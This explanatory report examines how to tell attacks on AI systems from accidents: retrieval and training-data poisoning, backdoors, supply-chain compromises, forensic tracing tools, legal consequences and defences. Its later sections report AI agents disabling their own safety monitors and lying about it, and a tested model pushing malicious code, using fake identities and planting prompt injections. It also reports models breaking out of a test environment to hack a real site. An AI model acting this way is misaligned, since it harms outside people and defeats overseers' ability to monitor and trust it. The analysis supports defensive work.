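Many chatbots and search assistants now search the web while they answer and add passages from the pages they find to the model's input. A false page can then cause a false answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the error stops once the page drops out of the search results. Deleting the page doesn't correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

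News reports often call both of these poisoning. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's search assistant falsely told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. Reporters traced the story to a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI systems, where a post said that Trump had died on 7 June. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), the community had gained 46,000 followers since January. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the information.

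Details on the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* page suggest that the model found the falsehood through search and had not learned it in training. The assistant cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report as its sources, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Eighteen days would be very little time to collect new data, train a model on it and release it. DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Such a quick correction is also easier to explain if the falsehood was in the search results and not in the model's weights.

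The same confusion appears in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a blog post in which Schneier quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests the chatbots retrieved the article from the web rather than learning the claim in training.

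Attacks on retrieval already have a commercial use. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes companies and marketing agencies that fill Reddit, particularly a biohacking community, with fake and promotional posts to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI search. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which a retrieved snippet of just 13 words was often enough to make an AI agent produce spam. A marketer who posts such a snippet can also see whether it worked sooner than someone poisoning training data could.

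Text planted for retrieval can later become training data. The Reddit posts about rabies were public, so a crawler may have saved them, and Graf and colleagues showed that some comments of this kind survive the developers' filters. But Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the community because its posts were clearly satire. A language model that trains on the posts will also train on a huge number of pages that describe Trump as alive.

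### Artists and protesters

Some people want to affect training, not just search results. Nightshade, free software from researchers at the University of Chicago, alters pictures in ways a person hardly notices. An image generator trained on enough of these pictures learns a false association, such as between the word "dog" and the appearance of a cat. Artists use Nightshade to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. They clearly mean to tamper, but they can rarely find out whether a company collected the altered pictures, removed them or trained on them.

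Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, attempts something similar on language models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages. AI companies' crawlers are supposed to follow the links to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data. An anonymous participant told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consist of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", so the harm is clearly intended.

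Everything else is in doubt. Landymore did not know how many websites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter the data out. Seven months later, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* still described damage to future models as only possible. The project is also trying to cause general damage, the kind of poisoning that clean data protects best against. Halder and colleagues found that such damage to a language model depends on the poisoned share of its training data, and the web already contains a great deal of buggy code that nobody planted. If the project got a billion tokens into a corpus of ten trillion, they would make up 0.01% of it.

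### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, puts the network at more than 190 websites and 3.6 million articles in 2024.

The network publishes propaganda on purpose, but outsiders are inferring that it does so to influence AI models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, which thought the network was aimed at chatbots rather than at persuading individuals. Writers on disinformation call this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

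Some of the network's text has probably reached training data. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their own data, and they knew of no earlier developer that had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. As a rough estimate, if crawlers saved a tenth of the 3.6 million articles and 5.5% of those passed other developers' filters, the rate Graf and colleagues measured for pages with planted comments, about 20,000 articles would remain. At 500 tokens each, they would hold ten million tokens, or 0.0001% of a corpus of ten trillion. That is a tenth of the smallest share Graf and colleagues tested, and removing duplicates could shrink it further, since the network mostly copies other people's material.

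Two tests of whether the network changed chatbots' answers reached very different results. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put the figure at 5%. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they mentioned it only to flag it as disinformation.

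In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 answers that cited Pravda, about two-thirds warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, while a third presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports.

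How often the answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers to them cited Pravda. Another five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia, and these accounted for the other 20 citations. Three prompts about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations mostly to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds only unreliable ones.

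This is good evidence about retrieval but weak evidence about training. A model that has learned a false claim can repeat it without citing a source, so counting links to Pravda cannot show what the model learned. At least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the citations of Pravda came from Microsoft's Copilot. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites, made them up or agreed with the wording of the question. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test every alternative and that 416 answers are a small sample.

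Data voids and deliberate grooming can also occur together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media cover the subject, and that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a campaign can benefit from voids without aiming at them, because a false claim that few other pages discuss has little competition in search results or training data.

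Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes some chatbot errors about Russia to deliberate corruption, but its evidence is NewsGuard's test, so it does not add a second measurement. By contrast, in a small test described by the University of Technology Sydney (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims from NewsGuard's test and linked to fact-checkers. The test's author calls it anecdotal.

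If a chatbot repeated Pravda's claims with its search function switched off, that would not prove it had learned them from Pravda. According to Axios, the network produces no original content and collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so a model could have learned the same claims from the original sources. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare their answers.

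### Does the 2023 statement still hold?

Carlini and colleagues' statement is out of date if it means that nobody has tried, since Poison Fountain and the Reddit community both advertise their attempts. Given the size of the Pravda network, it is probably also out of date if it means that no planted propaganda has ever entered a web-scale dataset, though nobody has shown that the network's owners intended to influence AI training.

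The most direct claim that planted text changed a widely used model comes from 0DIN, a programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models. It reported in 2025 that a published jailbreak text had entered the training data of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that a user could then get R1 to ignore its restrictions. 0DIN's evidence was that this worked without a live internet connection. That shows R1 wasn't looking the text up online, but ordinary jailbreaks also work without a connection and without any poisoning. Confirming the claim would require finding the text in DeepSeek's training data, or showing that the same request fails on a comparable model that was never trained on it.

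The statement still holds if it means that no attack through a web-scale dataset has been shown to change a major model. 0DIN's claim comes closest to a counterexample, but its evidence is too weak to settle the question.

### Tampering with training code and software

The clearest accusation of tampering with an algorithm is against an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The company dismissed him in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. He worked on the advertising technology team. Users of Chinese social media said that he had disrupted training on more than 8,000 specialised chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these reports exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected.

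The company then sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleges that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. He has repeatedly denied involvement, and the court had not yet heard the case when TechNode published its report. Legal experts cited in the report thought the sum matched direct losses such as wasted computing power. If ByteDance's account is right, he did tamper with training, but to disrupt a colleague's or a team's work, and no product changed as a result.

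Outside attackers have also compromised machine-learning software, usually for other reasons. In December 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, a popular library for training models, announced that somebody had uploaded a malicious package under the same name as one that PyTorch's test version needed. For several days, people who installed that version got the malicious package, which copied files and system information from their computers. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files contained code that connected the user's computer to an attacker's.

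Both attacks used a supply chain that could also deliver a backdoor, but the malicious code targeted the computer and did not change the models' behaviour. Someone who can run code on a developer's machine could also alter the loss function or the weights, as the experiments on algorithm integrity showed. These attackers had that opportunity but stole files or gained remote access instead.

### What incident collections count

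Public collections of AI incidents are one place to look for evidence of how common tampering is. Booth (2026), writing in *Time*, describes one of them, the AI Incident Database, as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. The DuckDuckGo case in June 2026 was entry number 1,644, which gives a rough idea of the database's size. Reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

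The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies AI incidents by cause. The proportion caused intentionally has been rising, while the proportion due to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for a growing share of incidents each year, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all those reported. The intentional incidents are mostly attacks that use AI, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud, so their rise doesn't show that attacks on AI systems are replacing accidents.

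Timing could help separate them. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, the classification also records whether a risk arises before or after deployment. Tampering with training should be classified as intentional and pre-deployment, but so should a company's decision to build a harmful product, so a count of incidents in both categories would not isolate tampering.

The classifications also contain errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) says that language models classify the reports because there are too many for people to review carefully. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a separate incident monitor, attributes the false answer to "poisoned training or input data". An AI system wrote that explanation too. A count of poisoning cases based on the monitor's descriptions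 would include this attack, although the evidence suggests it did not affect training.

MITRE ATLAS, the matrix that grew out of Microsoft's catalogue of failures, publishes case studies of attacks on AI, including Tay and the PyTorch package. Some are real incidents and others are researchers' demonstrations, so the number of case studies is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which ones criminals choose.

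All these collections depend on somebody noticing a failure and writing about it. They are therefore more likely to include a search engine announcing the death of a president, which makes the news within days, than a classifier misjudging one company's files, which may never attract a reporter. Even known cases can stay private. ByteDance reported its intern to industry associations and his university, but made no public statement until about two months after dismissing him, when rumours had already spread online.

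### Few attacks or poor detection?

Known attacks so far give little support to the claim that attackers favour training data and algorithms. The attacks with a visible effect worked through search results or stole files from computers. But attackers have the most reason to tamper with training when carrying out the attacks that would be hardest to detect, so how much weight to give the absence of known cases depends on how likely we would be to discover one.

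Suppose n attacks have succeeded and each has an independent chance d of becoming public. The probability that the public knows of none is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If half of all successful attacks become known, there is only a 6% chance that four attacks would all stay unknown. If only one in 20 becomes known, there is a 5% chance that even 58 attacks would all stay unknown. A lack of known attacks is therefore good evidence that there haven't been many easily noticed ones, but there could still have been a few dozen that were well hidden.

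The value of d depends on the attack. Sabotage that ruins a training run wastes expensive computing time, so the developers will look for a cause. Protesters announce what they are doing. A backdoor can stay hidden until the attacker uses it, and even then the failure may look like an ordinary mistake.

A search by Carlini and colleagues shows how hard it is to find poisoned data. They checked two image datasets for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images. For the smaller dataset, CC3M, they had the original images to compare. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, only one fit the pattern, and its owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The speculator was not trying to tamper with AI training data, but anyone who downloaded the dataset would have trained on the advertisement paired with the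 original images' captions.

The larger dataset, LAION-400M, was much harder to check. By August 2022, about 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed noticeably, and 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. Websites often resize, replace or remove pictures for innocent reasons. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. If an attacker had replaced 1,000 images, as the researchers did in their own experiment, only about one in every 183,000 changed images would have been poisoned.

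## How can investigators tell an attack from an accident?

Carlini and colleagues searched for poisoned images without knowing of any failure those images had caused. An investigator who starts from a failure has more evidence. Suppose again that a car has misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The car's log looks the same whether or not somebody planned the error, so the investigator has to check who changed the system, when else it fails, who benefits from the failure, and what happens after a repair.

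### Four kinds of evidence

Access and change records show which account was used to alter the training data, code or weights, and when. If all the mislabelled sign photographs came from one account, on a night with no scheduled work, sabotage becomes more likely. But somebody may have stolen the account, and the records don't show why the person made the change.

Investigators can also overlook the relevant record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's briefing by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that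 two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusions.

Failures that occur mostly under one narrow condition suggest a backdoor. Suppose a self-driving car mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Investigators could test the car's model on stop signs with 50 different stickers. If it misreads most of them, the developers probably trained it on too few signs with stickers. If it misreads only signs with the original sticker, somebody may have planted that sticker as a trigger. But a local band might have put the same sticker on many speed limit signs that the developers photographed for training, in which case the model would have learned by accident to associate the sticker with speed limits.

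The fact that someone benefited from a failure is weaker evidence of an attack, because most failures benefit somebody. Any fault in a company's product, for example, helps its competitors. Some attackers, like the users who baited Tay for fun, gain nothing that an investigator could trace. Others may try to frame an innocent party by choosing an error that benefits it.

Adaptation after a fix is stronger evidence of an attack, since an accidental fault doesn't change to get around a repair. If the developers block one sticker and a different one causes the same error a week later, an attacker may be adapting to the fix. But an accidental fault can also reappear in a new form if the repair didn't remove its cause. A lack of adaptation doesn't rule out an attack either, because someone who poisoned the training data may have no chance to adapt until the developers train another model.

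### Why strong evidence may not be enough

If attacks are rare, an accident can remain the more likely explanation even when there is good evidence of an attack. Suppose that out of 2,000 odd failures, 10 are attacks and 1,990 are accidents, and that a certain clue appears in 80% of attacks and 4% of accidents. The clue will then appear in 8 attacks and about 80 accidents, so a failure with that clue has only about a 9% chance (8/88) of being an attack.

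The general rule uses odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of an accident:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence in an attack / probability of the evidence in an accident)

Here the odds rise from 1/199 to 20/199. The table shows how much the answer depends on the starting point.

| Share of odd failures that are deliberate | Probability of attack after one such clue | After two independent ones |
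|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 9% | 67% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 17% |

The last column applies only if the clues are independent. For example, investigators might find that a single sticker causes the error and that a batch of training photographs shows the sticker on speed limit signs. These clues are not independent, because an accidental association would produce both. Counting them separately would overstate the case for an attack.

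Nobody has measured what share of AI failures are caused by attacks, and it must vary between systems. Spammers constantly try to defeat spam filters, so an odd failure there deserves more suspicion than one in an app that sorts holiday photos.

### From a bad output back to the training data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that starts with one misclassified input and looks for the training examples responsible. The tool needs the model, all its training data, the exact input and the wrong answer the model gave.

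The tool first estimates how forgetting each training example would change the model's final layer, and sorts the examples into two groups, each with similar effects. It then makes the model forget one group by retraining it to give an uninformative answer on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the tool rules out the forgotten group. It then splits the remaining examples and repeats the process until it can rule out no more.

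This works because innocent data doesn't contribute to a backdoor. If 1,000 of 10,000 images are poisoned and the model forgets 4,000 innocent ones, the poisoned share rises from 10% to about 17%, and the backdoor gets no weaker. An ordinary mistake depends on the fine details of the model's decision boundary, so forgetting any large group of images should disturb it. If the tool can't clear either group in the first round, it rules out poisoning as the cause.

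Shan and colleagues tested the tool on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures each. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it flagged between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples. Average search times ranged from two minutes to three and a half hours. Influence functions, an older method that estimates each example's contribution separately, scored below 69% on both measures for a small image dataset. On a larger one, the method had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

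Attackers who tried to evade the tool mostly weakened their attacks. In one test, making poisoned images resemble innocent ones reduced the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%. Even then, 95.9% of the examples that the tool identified as the cause were poisoned.

Even with these results, investigators would need to be careful before accusing anyone. In one experiment, about 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and at the reported rates the tool would also have flagged about 25 unpoisoned images. The tool gave no false alarms on 500 ordinary errors and 2,000 evasion attacks, but with only 500 ordinary errors tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if one in 200 odd failures came from poisoning and the tool caught every case, only about 46% of its alarms would be correct.

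The tool can identify the data that caused an error, but not whether someone corrupted that data on purpose. The tests used random ordinary mistakes and did not include errors caused by a batch of accidentally mislabelled images. Such a batch affects training in the same way as a poisoned one, so the tool would probably trace errors to it too. Shan and colleagues also warn of "false flag" attacks, in which somebody crafts a failure so that the tool traces it to an innocent supplier. They say that assigning blame requires reliable records of where the data came from and a person to confirm the finding.

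Attacks are much harder to identify in language models. The backdoor tests with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data, and the largest dataset had 2.6 million images. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models by poisoning a far smaller share. An outside investigator also usually can't see a commercial model's training data.

Later work has extended tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing a misclassification to the participants who caused it. The researchers proved that the method separates malicious from innocent participants under a formal definition of poisoning. It also worked in experiments on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it.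 But the trace can lead to a victim, such as a hospital whose records somebody corrupted without its knowledge.

### Searching the finished model for a trigger

Investigators without the training data can look for a trigger in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that would make the model give many different images the same answer, and repeats the search for every possible answer. If most answers require changing about 100 pixels but "speed limit" requires changing only nine, those nine pixels may be a trigger.

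Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small. Shan and colleagues point out that it and three other defences failed against a backdoor triggered by everyday objects such as glasses. When they adapted Neural Cleanse and three other defences to trace poisoned data, some worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones. A small natural feature can also cause a false alarm, because Neural Cleanse measures how easily a change alters the model's answer, not how the model came to respond to that change.

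Investigators have far more possible triggers to check in text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of five tokens. Investigators may also not know what the backdoor does, so they may not recognise a trigger even after trying it. A known failure helps because it supplies at least one input that contains the trigger, if there is one. They can then remove parts of that input until the failure stops.

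A scan that finds no trigger in a model is weak evidence that a failure was accidental. In 2025, detectors found nothing in Chen and colleagues' uncompiled models, and in 2026, detectors did little better than guessing on Choudhary and colleagues' models. Finding a trigger can still support a suspicion of attack.

### Grok's unauthorised changes

Sometimes a company knows what changed in its AI system, but outsiders can't tell why. In February 2025, users found that the standing instructions for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, thinking it would help. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions but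 did not publicly name the person or explain the motive.

An unauthorised change is not always an attack. If the February explanation is right, the employee broke the company's rules but did not intend to make Grok fail, so the result was an accidental failure. The May change could have been sabotage, a political act or another misguided attempt to help. xAI's internal records might settle the question, but the company has an interest in how the public interprets them, because calling a change unauthorised moves the blame from the company to an individual.

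When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed its own software update. A reader could not have told from the offensive posts alone which of these incidents involved an unauthorized change.

### When an AI agent does the tampering

The Korea Times reported two cases at OpenAI that pose a different difficulty, because software made the change without anyone telling it to.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts on 3 October 2026 while repairing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited sending messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't.

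OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents weakened an internal monitoring system. It could not say whether they had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring, and it did not consider the incidents its most severe (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). A model's false denial that it removed a monitor is weaker evidence of guilt than a human employee's would be, because models also misreport their work when they have done nothing wrong.

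A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute told AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It also planted prompt injections to attack other people's AI coding assistants. A human reviewer rejected the code.

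When somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. An investigator at the targeted project would have seen deception, persistence and a response to each obstacle, and would reasonably have concluded that a person was responsible. AISI found the cause because an alert flagged unusual network traffic and its staff could then read the agent's transcripts.

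In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the test. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked directly in the same situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

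A person who behaved this way would seem to have acted knowingly. This is less certain for a model, because training may affect how it answers questions differently from how it acts during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it continue. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too.

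The behaviour also occurred in other scenarios. In 100 other simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0% to 8%. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm. The comparison between models is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools' results were fabricated, and newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested.

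### Accident, attack or a third kind?

These cases are accidents under the older classifications. Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking and harmful side effects as unintentional failures, and Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) argues that a rogue agent need not have malicious intent and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods outside its authorised scope.

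A victim's own logs may not show whether a breach was an attack or an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test, on which OpenAI had told them to score as highly as possible. Hugging Face saw roughly 17,000 hostile actions and blamed an "external AI agent". OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face could see from its logs what the agent did, but any instructions the agent had been given could be found only in OpenAI's records.

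Mishcon de Reya argues that threat models can no longer assume that only humans are capable of intelligent adversarial behaviour. On this view, defenders should treat an AI agent that behaves this way as an attacker, whatever its origin. Some experts quoted by Cohen and colleagues instead blame "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people chose to disable the safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) leans towards a separate category, treating its own case as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

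A third category is useful here because the agent behaved like an attacker even though no person wanted the harm. Calling the developers attackers would therefore be wrong. But the agent searched for weaknesses and changed its methods when they failed, so the statistics of random faults don't describe its behaviour. Calling the incident an accident is accurate about the people involved but doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do next. These investigations don't settle whether the agent itself had intentions.

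### What depends on the verdict

Criminal law has no such third category. In the UK, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya thinks that intent was missing in the Hugging Face case. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this could apply to a company that tests a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection.

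Their theory has a gap, because the damage need only be reckless but the access must be intentional. They cite the 1991 case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to confine its models. No court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

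Someone who deliberately poisons a model through an ordinary user account may not break any rules on access, as Siva Kumar and colleagues noted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a person with valid access to information does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act just by using that access for an improper purpose. An employee who sabotages training data may therefore be easier to prosecute for intentionally causing damage than for unauthorized access, but prosecutors would have to prove intent.

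Civil liability depends less on malice. Victims of a violation can sue under the US statute, and a company may be negligent even if nobody meant any harm. An outside attack may help the company's defence, as Qi and colleagues explained. But Mishcon de Reya warns that after the Hugging Face breach, the next company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such an accident. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks they considered. Those records would also help an investigator tell a bad decision from sabotage.

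Organisations must sometimes report an incident before anyone knows its cause. The European Union's data protection law covers both accidental and unlawful breaches of personal data, and generally gives organisations 72 hours to notify the regulator. Its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, in which the organisation must state, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act. Tracing poisoned data can take far longer than these deadlines allow, so the first official classification may be little more than a guess.

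Many cyber insurance policies also treat a malicious intrusion and an ordinary system failure as separate kinds of loss, with different limits. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. Evidence of an attacker could therefore help a policyholder's claim, but the claim could fail if the evidence also shows that the attacker worked for a government.

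## Do defences against accidents also stop attacks?

When Alice sends Bob a message with a 32-bit checksum, random corruption gets past his check only about once in four billion times. An attacker, Eve, gets past it every time because she can compute a matching checksum for any message. Lin and colleagues use this example to distinguish error-detecting codes, which protect against noise, from cryptography, which protects against adversaries. If Alice and Bob share a secret key and use a 128-bit authentication code, Eve can only guess the code, and a guess succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. The authentication code also catches noise, so in this case the defence against attacks also protects against accidents.

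Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two optimisation problems. Someone who is guarding against accidents wants a low average loss under the conditions the system will normally meet:

minimise over systems: average loss

Someone who is guarding against an attacker wants a low loss under whichever attack works best on that particular system:

minimise over systems: (maximum over attacks: loss)

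A defence that works well against accidents can work badly against attacks, because an attacker can study it before choosing how to attack. Qi and colleagues give the example of training a model to refuse harmful requests and screening its inputs and outputs. These measures reduce accidental harm, but jailbreaks get around them. Qi and colleagues think developers should judge the measures separately against accidents and against attacks, whereas some critics conclude that they are useless.

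### What the usual reliability tools catch

Testing on held-out examples catches mistakes common enough to appear in the sample, but it misses a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test set. A poisoned model can even score higher than an unpoisoned one. When Hu and colleagues tested their finished command-line agents with 4 billion weights on ordinary requests, the poisoned agents got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned one.

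Redundancy protects against independent failures. Suppose three models read each road sign and the majority decides. If each is independently wrong 1% of the time, at least two will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three learned from the same poisoned photographs, they may all misread a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it, and the vote won't help. Redundancy works against an attacker only if the models don't share the data, code or supplier that the attacker has tampered with.

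Outlier removal catches a misplaced decimal point or readings from a broken sensor, but an attacker can make planted examples look typical. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the output of Poison Fountain, the service that offers faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers, in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Its text was more predictable than a sample of real web text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42. A filter that removed the least predictable text would therefore tend to remove real pages first.

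Deduplication catches a newsletter stored 20 times, and it also works against an attacker who repeats the same text. Zhang and colleagues found 179 saved pages in Common Crawl from one homemade tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages, but only 55 were distinct. By contrast, 98% of the 2,000 responses they collected from Poison Fountain were unique, and all 14 of its pages in the archive were different. Deduplication also did not change how many of the comments planted by Graf and colleagues got through.

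Monitoring a deployed system's error rate catches a gradual decline, for example when customers start to write differently. It can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses it. Monitoring an agent's actions is more useful, because a backdoored agent has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger is. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in an isolated environment with as few permissions as possible, and requiring approval for risky commands.

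Limits of this kind also stop an agent that issues the same command by mistake, because they don't depend on why the agent issued it. They are among the few reliability tools that work about equally well against accidents and attacks. They would do less against a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws into programs, since no single command would look dangerous.

### Hashes and snapshots

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Unlike with a simple checksum, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But anyone can compute the hash of a new file, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash is in the same position as Eve. The hash protects users only if it reaches them by a route that the attacker doesn't control.

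Image datasets that consist of web addresses meet this condition. Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the dataset's list, so anyone who downloads the images can detect a replaced one by checking it against a hash in the list. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of their ten datasets included hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two didn't check them. The maintainers of six more datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a checking option to the program that made 75% of the download requests they had observed.

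Strict checking rejects many harmless images because websites change their pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original hash. A developer who rejected every mismatch would be left with a third of the original dataset. Checking with a perceptual hash, which tolerates resizing and other small changes, would keep more images. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it, because an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

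Wikipedia needs a different defence, since its articles are supposed to change. The attack on its snapshots depends on the attacker knowing when the software will copy an article. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, the attacker could not time the edit this way. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so they would usually remove the edit before the article was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles, though it would protect fewer if the attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

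Their other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Of the edits that volunteers eventually revert in the English edition, they revert about 50% within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The delay would therefore cut the share of this vandalism left in the snapshot from about 50% to about 10%. Neither proposal would help much with rarely read articles or languages with few editors, where vandalism lasts longer.

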